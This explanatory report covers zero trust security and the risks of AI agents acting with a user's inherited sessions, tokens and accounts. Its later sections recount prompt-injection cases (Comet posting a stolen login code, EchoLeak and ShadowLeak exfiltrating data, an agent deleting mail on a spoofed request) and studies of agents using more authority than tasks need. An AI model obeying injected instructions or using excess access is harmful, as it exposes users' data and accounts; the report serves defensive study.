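# Zero Trust Security for AI Agents That Act with a User's Credentials

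## What is zero trust, and how do people and software normally get access?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system decides each access request on current evidence and never grants access because of network location or an earlier login. The evidence may include who is asking, which device they are using, whether it has current security updates, and whether the request fits their usual work. Organisations use zero trust mainly for staff who access email, files and business applications from many places.

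Zero trust grew out of the failure of the trusted internal network. In the traditional model described by Google (2019), a device gained access to a company's services by connecting to a privileged network, so an intruder who got past the outer defences met little resistance inside. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted, including internal traffic, and called this model Zero Trust. Google took a similar approach for its own staff, called BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) reported that the company was removing the need for a privileged intranet and moving its corporate applications to the internet.

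### Signing in

Much of the vocabulary of access control is older than the web. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authenticating (verifying the identity of whoever makes a request) from authorising (granting that party access to certain information). It uses the word "principal" for the entity that holds an authorisation and is therefore the unit of accountability in the system. Usually the principal is a person with an account.

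Suppose an employee opens her company's expenses application. In many companies, the application redirects her browser to an identity provider, the service that signs users in and issues tokens to the applications they use, instead of checking her password itself. She proves her identity to the provider with a password or a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key, stored on her phone or computer or in her password manager, that signs a one-time challenge from the provider. Its secret part is never sent to the website, and it works only for the site it belongs to, so it is much harder to steal with a fake login page.

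After the password, the provider may ask for a second factor, which is a different kind of evidence, such as a code from an app on her phone. Requiring more than one factor is called multifactor authentication. The provider then sends her browser back to the expenses application with a signed statement of who she is, and the application lets her in. When she opens the payroll application an hour later, it redirects her browser to the same provider, which already has a session with her and can confirm who she is without asking for the password again. Using one login for many applications is called single sign-on.

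The expenses application still has to recognise her on the next click. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, mostly keeps no information from one request to the next, so the server gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request to show that the user has already signed in. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the current draft of the technical specification, gives an example in which the server sends a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42, and the browser returns the same string in later requests. The expenses application's server uses such a string to find the employee's session.

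The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, state the general rule that a session continues because the user's software has a secret that the service issued at sign-in. An ordinary session cookie shows only that the software has this secret, so the service can't tell from the cookie who clicked or whether anyone did.

### Access for other software

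Programs also need access to people's data, and a crude way to grant it is for the user to share her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this causes. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The user cannot cut off one program without cutting off all of them, because the only way to do it is to change the password. A break-in at any of these programs exposes everything the password protects.

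OAuth, the standard defined in Hardt's document, replaces the shared password with an access token, a temporary credential that a program presents to a service to show what the program may do. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Typically, the printing service sends her browser to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. She signs in and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees her password. The authorization server sends a short code back through her browser, and the printing service exchanges it for an access token. The printing service then presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos.

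Each token has a scope, the set of permissions it grants. A scope might let the printing service read photos but not delete them. When the token expires, the service may use a second credential, a refresh token, to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without proof that the presenter is the original recipient. Software can also use its own credentials to get a token for itself when it controls the data or the owner has arranged access beforehand. A nightly backup job might work this way, with no user present.

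### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them underlie nearly everything in zero trust. One is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In their example of an airline booking system, a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list. The airline may want to withhold the list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

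Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A session cookie is a compromise on the second point. The application can still check on each click whether this employee may open this file, but it relies on a login that may be hours old to identify the request as hers.

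Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it, including when it is uncertain. When the stakes are high, separation of privilege requires two keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that a single deception is not enough to gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder also call for psychological acceptability, which means that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine.

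### The seven tenets

The standard account of zero trust is Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, which NIST issued in August 2020. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Its seven tenets, in plain words, are these:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. That includes cloud applications, and it can include employees' own devices if they reach company systems.
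2. Being on the office network earns no trust. A request from a desk at headquarters must meet the same security requirements as one from a café, and all communication needs protection.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privileges that the task needs. Access to one resource does not automatically open another.
4. The decision follows a policy that responds to circumstances. The policy considers the identity, the application and the state of the device, and it may also consider the time, the place and earlier behaviour.
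5. The organisation monitors the security of its devices and software and assumes none of them to be safe. It may refuse all connections from a laptop with a known vulnerability.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation keeps reassessing trust afterwards. It may ask the user to sign in again after a set time, or when it detects unusual activity.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

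NIST calls these tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and its wording is loose about when access must be checked. The definition refers to decisions on each request, but the third tenet refers to sessions, and NIST allows that the evaluation behind a particular transaction may have happened only "sometime recently". A company can therefore follow the tenets in good faith and still accept a session cookie for much of the day.

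The tenets cover work within an organisation or with its partners. They exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing services because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on its customers, although NIST adds that some zero trust policies may suit registered customers. For example, an employer can require a managed laptop for access to a work account, but a shop generally cannot require one for access to a customer account.

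### The path of one request

Two components sit between a requester and a resource. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it accordingly. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection.

In an example from NIST, a worker wants to reach a human resources database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. NIST calls this program an "agent", an older use of the word that has nothing to do with language models. The engine checks the request against the worker's identity and privileges, the laptop's software and security updates, the requirements for this database, and current reports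 of attacks. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel for encrypted data between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The gateway and the laptop program together form the enforcement point. The administrator closes the channel when the work ends, or earlier if a session times out or a security alert arrives.

NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. It compares this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers move freely after passing one security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot control what happens past it, so zero trust puts checkpoints as close to each resource as possible to keep the area behind them small.

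The engine can evaluate each request on its own or in light of the account's recent history. NIST prefers using history where the equipment allows it, and gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the number passes 100, a system that evaluates each request on its own may miss the change, because she is allowed to open each record. A system that compares requests with her past activity can raise an alert, though an intruder who stays close to her normal use is harder to detect.

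No single product provides zero trust. For a later practice guide, NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example implementations from commercial technology. One widely used component is conditional access, a set of rules at the identity provider that allow, block or add a check to a sign-in based on the user, device, location and risk. Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?* describes these rules as if-then statements, such as "if a user wants to open Microsoft 365, then they must complete multifactor authentication." A rule can also depend on circumstances. In an example from Microsoft's *Describe Azure conditional access*, a user might need to pass a second check at an unexpected location but not at a known one. These rules take effect after the first factor, so they add to the password or passkey. Microsoft has also begun to extend them to AI agents that have their own identities.

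### AI agents and the choice of action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, websites or other software. It usually works in a loop. The program gives the model the user's goal and a description of the current situation, the model chooses the next action, and the program performs it and returns the result to the model for the next step. A browser agent is an AI agent that reads and operates web pages, often in the user's own signed-in browser. If asked to file a hotel bill as an expense, it might search the user's email for the invoice, download it, open the expenses application and fill in the form.

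Zero trust can apply to software as well as people. NIST uses the word "subject" for whatever requests access, including applications and other non-human entities. An agent with its own account could be a subject with its own permissions and activity record. Problems arise when the agent uses a person's account, because the policy engine then evaluates the person rather than the agent.

NIST acknowledges that someone with stolen credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. Kindervag's main example shows how long such misuse can go unnoticed. Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software for credit bureaus, had access to clients' passwords and sold credit reports to criminals. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports until 2002, and about 30,000 people had their identities stolen. It was a customer of the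 bureaus, not the bureaus themselves, that discovered the scheme. Kindervag notes that Cummings and his associates took great care to cover their tracks. He also makes the general point that network traffic cannot reveal the intentions of whoever generates it.

Some recent writing on agents therefore separates access from action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "access control" for which data a program may reach, and "action control" for what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do, as decided at the moment of action. The terms are specific to that work and not yet standard, but the distinction is useful because ordinary sign-in controls access and does little to control actions.

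Normal access control assumes that either the signed-in person or fixed code chooses each action. When a form arrives with a valid session cookie, the website treats it as the choice of the person who signed in. When a user approves the printing service, she expects its developers to have already decided what it does with her photos. A browser agent in her signed-in browser doesn't fit this assumption, because she sets the goal but the model chooses the steps as it goes, partly based on what it reads on the pages it visits. The website receives the same cookie it would have received from her.

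## What does an agent inherit when it works through a user's browser or accounts?

An agent can inherit its user's sessions (through session cookies, for example), tokens, passwords or computer account. It uses these inherited credentials as they are, with all the access they carry. They reach the agent through four channels, which differ in how much access they give and how that access ends.

| Channel | What the agent holds | How its requests look to the service | When the access ends |
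|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The password, which can start new sessions at any time | A login by the user, perhaps from an unfamiliar device | When the user changes the password and the service closes any open sessions |
| Live browser session | Use of the browser, with cookies for every site where the user is signed in | The user's own clicks, usually from her own device | When the user stops the agent or signs out, or when each session expires |
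| Delegated token | A token with set permissions at one service | Requests from an application that the user approved | When the token expires and nothing renews it, or when someone revokes it |
| Local computer account | The files, programs and stored keys that the user's account can open | The user at work on her own machine | When the agent stops running, though any keys it has copied work until someone replaces them |

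### Passwords, tokens and local accounts

Sharing a password with an agent brings back the problems that led to OAuth, including giving the agent access to the whole account. Multifactor authentication prevents this only if the user doesn't also share the code. Passkeys are harder to share. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a new type of credential for agents, notes that agents cannot use passkeys directly because each login needs a gesture from a person.

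NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that sharing personal and work credentials with agents has quickly become common. The post draws on public comments and discussions with organisations in the field, but gives no figures. Its main objection is the loss of accountability, which matters most for payments and health records, where an organisation may later have to prove who authorised an action. The problem is harder for consumer services than for employers, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

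The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls credential sharing the most pressing security threat from agents today. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains standards for signing in. Its members report that private equity firms run AI assistants on partners' logins to search email and documents during company acquisitions, and that insurers' agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the person. The foundation does not name the firms or say how many there are.

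A delegated token should give an agent much narrower access, but often it doesn't. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. GitHub also offers narrower tokens, but one limited to what the summary needs wouldn't let the assistant change code, which it must do for the user's next task, fixing a failing build.

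Part of the excess comes from how scopes work. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope names a type of operation but not the details of a particular one. If a policy caps an agent's payments at $500 each and the user asks it to pay $100, the policy still allows a payment of $499. Tokens can also last far longer than the task. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store agent tokens that stay valid for four months, while the foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations.

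An agent that runs as a program on the user's computer normally has the same rights there as the user. It can open her documents, start her programs and find credentials that other software has left in files. *Agent Authenticator* lists examples from a programmer's machine: keys for logging in to servers, GitHub tokens, saved logins for cloud services and tokens for a software package registry. Anyone who copies one of these can use it from another machine. An agent that picks up such a token looks to the service like the program that obtained it. The agent can also start further programs, and its own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do.

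NIST recognises that local agents are convenient and that many developers prefer them. But it is concerned that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and has broad access from the start. Local agents also make it hard for an organisation to keep a central list of its agents.

### Why a browser session reaches furthest

A logged-in browser usually gives an agent the broadest access to online services. It may hold sessions for dozens of sites that have already accepted the user's second factor, while a shared password opens one account and a delegated token opens part of one. An identity provider password can also open many applications, but the agent would still need to get past the second factor. A local account gives equally broad access only if the agent can also use the browser or its stored cookies. This is often possible, and the OpenID Foundation includes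 browser sessions among the things that local agents inherit.

This breadth is partly because an ordinary session cookie has no scope. It identifies the user's login, and the application allows anything her account can do. An agent that she asked to check a delivery date can therefore also change the delivery address. Hossen (2026) notes in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that the application receives a valid session and authenticates each of the agent's requests as the user.

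Single sign-on extends this access to applications the user has not opened that day. Because she is already signed in to the identity provider, the agent can open any application that uses the company's single sign-on without entering a password, unless a rule requires a fresh check.

Under the same-origin policy, browsers prevent a script on one site from reading data from another. Two pages share an origin only if their scheme, host and port all match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of one site count as separate. The policy applies to scripts, so a person can still copy text from one tab and paste it into another.

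An agent with access to the user's tabs can move data automatically, as a script might, but through the same controls a person uses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent keeps what it reads on one site in its history and can later write it into a page on another site. The browser does not block this because no script has crossed the boundary between the sites.

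Wang and colleagues tested whether this could happen without an attacker. They embedded a page from one site, such as an email or insurance page, in a page from another. They then gave the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, tasks such as summarising everything on the page and writing the summary in a text box there. The agent copied data from the embedded page in every run, with all three language models tested. They saw no such copying when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted instructions. The consistent copying therefore depends on an unusual page layout, but it shows that the same-origin policy did not stop the agent.

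Blocking all transfers between sites would be impractical because many ordinary tasks involve moving data between sites. In one *SPIDES* (2026) test, the agent had to carry a product name from one site to another, and a safeguard that compared origins paused it for approval in all 25 runs.

### An illustrative example: Mara's three invoices

Mara, a hypothetical finance employee, asks a browser agent to copy three supplier invoices from her email into the accounts system. Single sign-on gives her browser access to twelve applications, and the agent inherits access to all twelve.

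| Application | What the task needs | What her session also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read three messages and download their attachments | Read and delete all her other mail, and send messages as Mara |
| Accounts system | Create three draft bills | Change suppliers' bank details and approve payments |
| Shared files | Nothing | Open, edit and share her team's folders and company-wide files |
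| Chat | Nothing | Read private conversations and post as Mara |
| Calendar | Nothing | See colleagues' appointments and cancel meetings |
| Expenses | Nothing | Submit claims and approve those of her team |
| Payroll | Nothing | See her payslips and change where her salary goes |
| Staff directory | Nothing | Look up colleagues' phone numbers and managers |
| Customer database | Nothing | Export customers' contact details |
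| Purchasing | Nothing | Place orders with suppliers |
| Contracts | Nothing | Sign documents as Mara |
| Travel booking | Nothing | Book trips at the company's expense |

If an agent inherits a set of permissions A from Mara and its task needs only the set P, its excess authority is E = A − P. The size of the excess depends on how narrowly we define a permission. Parkinson and colleagues treat each permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one particular message. By this definition, the agent needs access to three of Mara's messages, and its access to all the others is excess. Defining the permission as "read email" would hide most of that excess.

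Some of the excess is indirect. Parkinson and colleagues include anything an agent can do through other credentials it can reach. For example, Mara's mailbox may receive password-reset links for services outside the twelve applications, so an agent that can read her mail may be able to get into those accounts too.

An agent's needs also change during a task, so *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the excess permissions separately for each step. Once the agent has downloaded the third invoice, it no longer needs to read even those three messages, so that permission also becomes excess.

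Yu and colleagues wrote 12 short workflows involving storage, communication and cloud services to compare ways of granting access. They replayed these as fixed sequences of actions, without a language model. With full access, an average of 22.33 capabilities were still available at the end of a workflow, and 16.83 of them had never been needed. They also counted the capabilities that were unnecessary at each step and added up the counts. This total averaged 117.33 per workflow with full access and 26 when the agent had only the capabilities that the workflow needed at some point. Yu and colleagues chose the list of available capabilities themselves, so the figures are a worked calculation and weak evidence of how much excess access agents have in real workplaces.

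Real needs are also harder to list than the table suggests. If Mara asks for "this week's three invoices", the agent has to search her mailbox, and the results will include parts of other messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege to the data a tool returns to the model, as well as to the choice of tool and the details of each call.

### Dormant permissions

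Some of Mara's permissions are dormant, meaning that she never uses them and may not know they exist. Suppose that two years ago a manager accidentally gave the whole company access to notes about a legal dispute with one of the three suppliers. Mara could have opened the notes at any time, but she had no reason to look for them. Now she asks the agent to find the purchase order for that supplier's invoice. The agent searches all the shared files for the supplier's name, finds the notes and includes them in its answer.

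The agent passes every access check because Mara's account already had permission. The notes stayed private mainly because they were hard to find, and the agent's search makes finding them much easier. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try several routes to a goal and use data nobody expected them to use. They may even find credentials someone left behind, which would give them access beyond the user's own permissions.

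Unused permissions are common across computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts for tasks such as testing code, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. They think these extra permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them. Neither figure covers office files or how often an agent's search brings up something like the notes on the dispute.

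### How common is inherited access?

The only figures on how many organisations let agents work under a person's identity come from vendor-funded surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 31% chose a human user's identity, 43% a shared service account and 36% a dedicated identity for the agent. The answers add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

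In the same survey, 52% said that agents sometimes or often inherit access originally meant for a person or another system, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although most of these agreed only "somewhat". These answers reflect what professionals believe about their organisations, and nobody checked them against accounts or logs. The survey's summary overstates one result when it reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. The 68% are those that could not do so "very clearly", which may include some that can do it fairly well.

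The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association behind Baron's report, ran an earlier survey of 285 professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, another vendor, paid for it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the most common ways for agents to authenticate were static API keys (fixed strings that a program presents to a service), usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) puts API keys at 44%. These categories do not show how many agents used a particular person's credentials, because a username and password may belong to an account the company created for the agent.

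*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, examined excessive actions in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. Their software flagged 8,328 skills with suspicious actions. It then generated realistic user requests and ran each flagged skill with and without the suspicious action. An action counted as excessive if the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeded without it.

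The tests confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6% of the usable ones. One skill for tracking periods of focused work also contained instructions to collect details about the user's computer and past commands and send them out. Wu and colleagues checked the software against 200 skills they had labelled by hand, and it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The 9.6% excludes skills that run with broad permissions but never misuse them, so the share with excess authority is probably higher.

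Tools for building agents give them broad access by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, by running LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspecting the code of the other two. None had a built-in way to limit what an agent could do with the credentials it received. Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated an agent passing its token to a helper agent. The helper could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulation with the original token, but an average of only 1.5 with a token for its own task. The finding about the frameworks' defaults is more informative than the 8,100 figure, which reflects the size of the simulation they built. Both researchers work for a vendor, VotalAI.

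Agents also tend to use extra authority when they have it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents still chose a more powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

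## How does inherited access lead to harm?

An agent with inherited access can cause harm when someone other than the user steers it, or when it makes a mistake. Security researchers called the first problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

### The confused deputy

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging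 output file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and its own permission, rather than to a faulty line of code. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Its code was correct when programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Barring the compiler from writing in other directories would have blocked legitimate customer output, and a rule against the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed.

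Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their own permissions and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sets. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. He had none for the billing file, so the trick would have failed.

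An AI agent that reads an attacker's text can carry out the attacker's instructions with the user's authority. For example, an attacker might leave a comment under a news article that a user asks her agent to summarise. The model reads the comment along with the article and chooses actions that the comment suggests. The browser then performs those actions with the user's cookies, on sites where she is already logged in.

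The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to AI agents. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

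The Tymshare customer could influence only a file name used by Hardy's compiler, while someone who attacks an agent can influence which action it takes, so capabilities help less with agents. They would keep Mara's agent out of payroll, but the agent still needs to read invoices and create bills, so a dishonest email could lead it to create a false bill.

### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers usually steer someone else's agent through indirect prompt injection. They hide instructions in a page, email or file, which the agent reads and follows as if its user had given them. They only need a place to put text that the agent will read, not access to the agent itself.

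The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's content as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from information. A similar weakness in databases let attackers type database commands into web forms, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the form's contents separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no fixed format to check against, so the same fix is not available. Developers instead train models to ignore injected instructions and add software that looks for them. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out.

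OpenAI, which makes the Atlas browser, distinguishes this attack from older web threats because it targets the agent inside the browser. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the user or find a flaw in the browser's code, so a careful user with a fully updated browser can still be a victim.

The damage from an injection depends largely on the access the agent has inherited. An agent with no accounts may produce a misleading summary, but the same agent in Mara's browser, with access to her accounts, could change a supplier's bank details.

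### Why valid authentication does not help

Suppose an injected instruction leads Mara's agent to do that. The policy engine correctly identifies Mara's account, a session that began with her passkey, and a managed laptop with current updates in its usual location. The attacker never logged in, so there is no false login to detect. Because authentication only establishes whose session a request belongs to, it can't show that someone else's text prompted the request.

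A hijacked agent is harder to notice than a thief using stolen credentials. The thieves who took access tokens from the chat software Drift in 2025 had to present those tokens themselves, and a service may detect an unfamiliar network address. A hijacked browser agent works from the user's own device, so its address is less likely to stand out. The six agencies warn that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

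Asking Mara to sign in more often would not solve the problem either. She would pass the check, and the agent would carry on in the renewed session. Sometimes the agent can complete the login itself, as one did in a 2025 demonstration against Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity.

### Documented cases

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found the Comet vulnerability in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a user who opens a Reddit discussion and asks Comet to summarise it. One comment contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows. It finds the user's email address on her Perplexity account page and requests a one-time login code. It then opens Gmail, where she is already signed in, reads the code, and posts both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker can now log in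 to her Perplexity account, even though she only asked for a summary.

The same-origin policy, which restricts only scripts, did not prevent this. Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and made a first change within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then discovered that the fix was still incomplete and reported the problem again. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it was building a competing agent, but Perplexity's acknowledgement supports the basic finding.

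EchoLeak, discovered earlier, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a worker's email and the files she has access to. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, developed the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Later, she asks Copilot a question about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email cause Copilot to include confidential details in a web address in its answer. Her software automatically contacts that address to load an image, which sends the details to the attacker without her clicking anything.

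Microsoft's defences included a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for loading images. Reddy and Gujral show that the attack got past each of them in turn. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

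The same review describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email from the attacker led the agent to collect sensitive information from the inbox and send it out in a web request. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in logs on the user's device or in her company's monitoring of that device. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

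Similar weaknesses remained in 2026. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, as the security blog Darinor reports in *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Wang and colleagues had seen an agent copy data between sites without an attacker, and the Washington tests show that an attacker can also cause such transfers.

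In June, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

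*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a different route, in which a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome, and Chrome itself, despite the defences Google has built for its agent. Because the attack requires a malicious extension in the user's browser, it is weaker evidence that ordinary web pages are dangerous.

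### Demonstrations and real victims

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers, and ShadowLeak had no publicly known victims. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that it worked against a commercial product.

The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to notice. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. If the organisation had later checked its records, the activity would have looked like an employee's normal use of her assistant.

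There is better evidence that people are attempting such attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a dataset for testing software that detects injections. It has 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 of the pairs, the researchers observed the injection on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection does not show how many people wrote these injections, whether any agent obeyed them, or what they would have achieved.

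Detection is difficult. When researchers tested 16 models as detectors, even the most advanced ones often raised false alarms on harmless pages. An organisation that blocked every page a detector flagged would also interrupt much legitimate work.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures for a browser agent. Its August 2025 announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran autonomously, without the confirmations that the extension normally requests before risky actions. In one successful attack, the agent deleted messages in response to a request in an email that appeared to come from the user's employer. Anthropic then added safeguards, including better standing instructions for the model, a block on some categories of website, and software that detects suspicious content. These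 cut the attack success rate by about half, to 11.2%, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called a "catastrophic failure rate".

In its next test, in November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate was the share of individual attacks encountered by the model that worked. The notes *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarise figures for several later models from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks.

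Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that none of its three newest models had failed the original test, even without extra safeguards. The company retired that test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. By then it had two main safeguards: probes that scan incoming content for injections and warn the model, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the browser performs it.

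| Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| April 2026 system card | Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| April 2026 system card | Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| April 2026 system card | Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |
| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards from November 2025) |
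| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, red-teamers' attacks | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The rows do not form a single trend because the attacks and the methods of counting changed. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in that month's test, compared with 16.7% of the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the way it graded results, but stronger attacks probably explain most of the difference. An attack success rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a low rate may rise as attackers improve.

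In the red-teamers' test, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.5 before any safeguards were applied, and no attack got past Opus 5's safeguards. Anthropic checked the few successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. However, the company designed and ran these tests on its own product, and the figures cover only the attacks it had collected.

Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the system card for Opus 5 gives a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

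The security firm Gray Swan runs an external test of general prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Opus 5 then did better, with attackers succeeding in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

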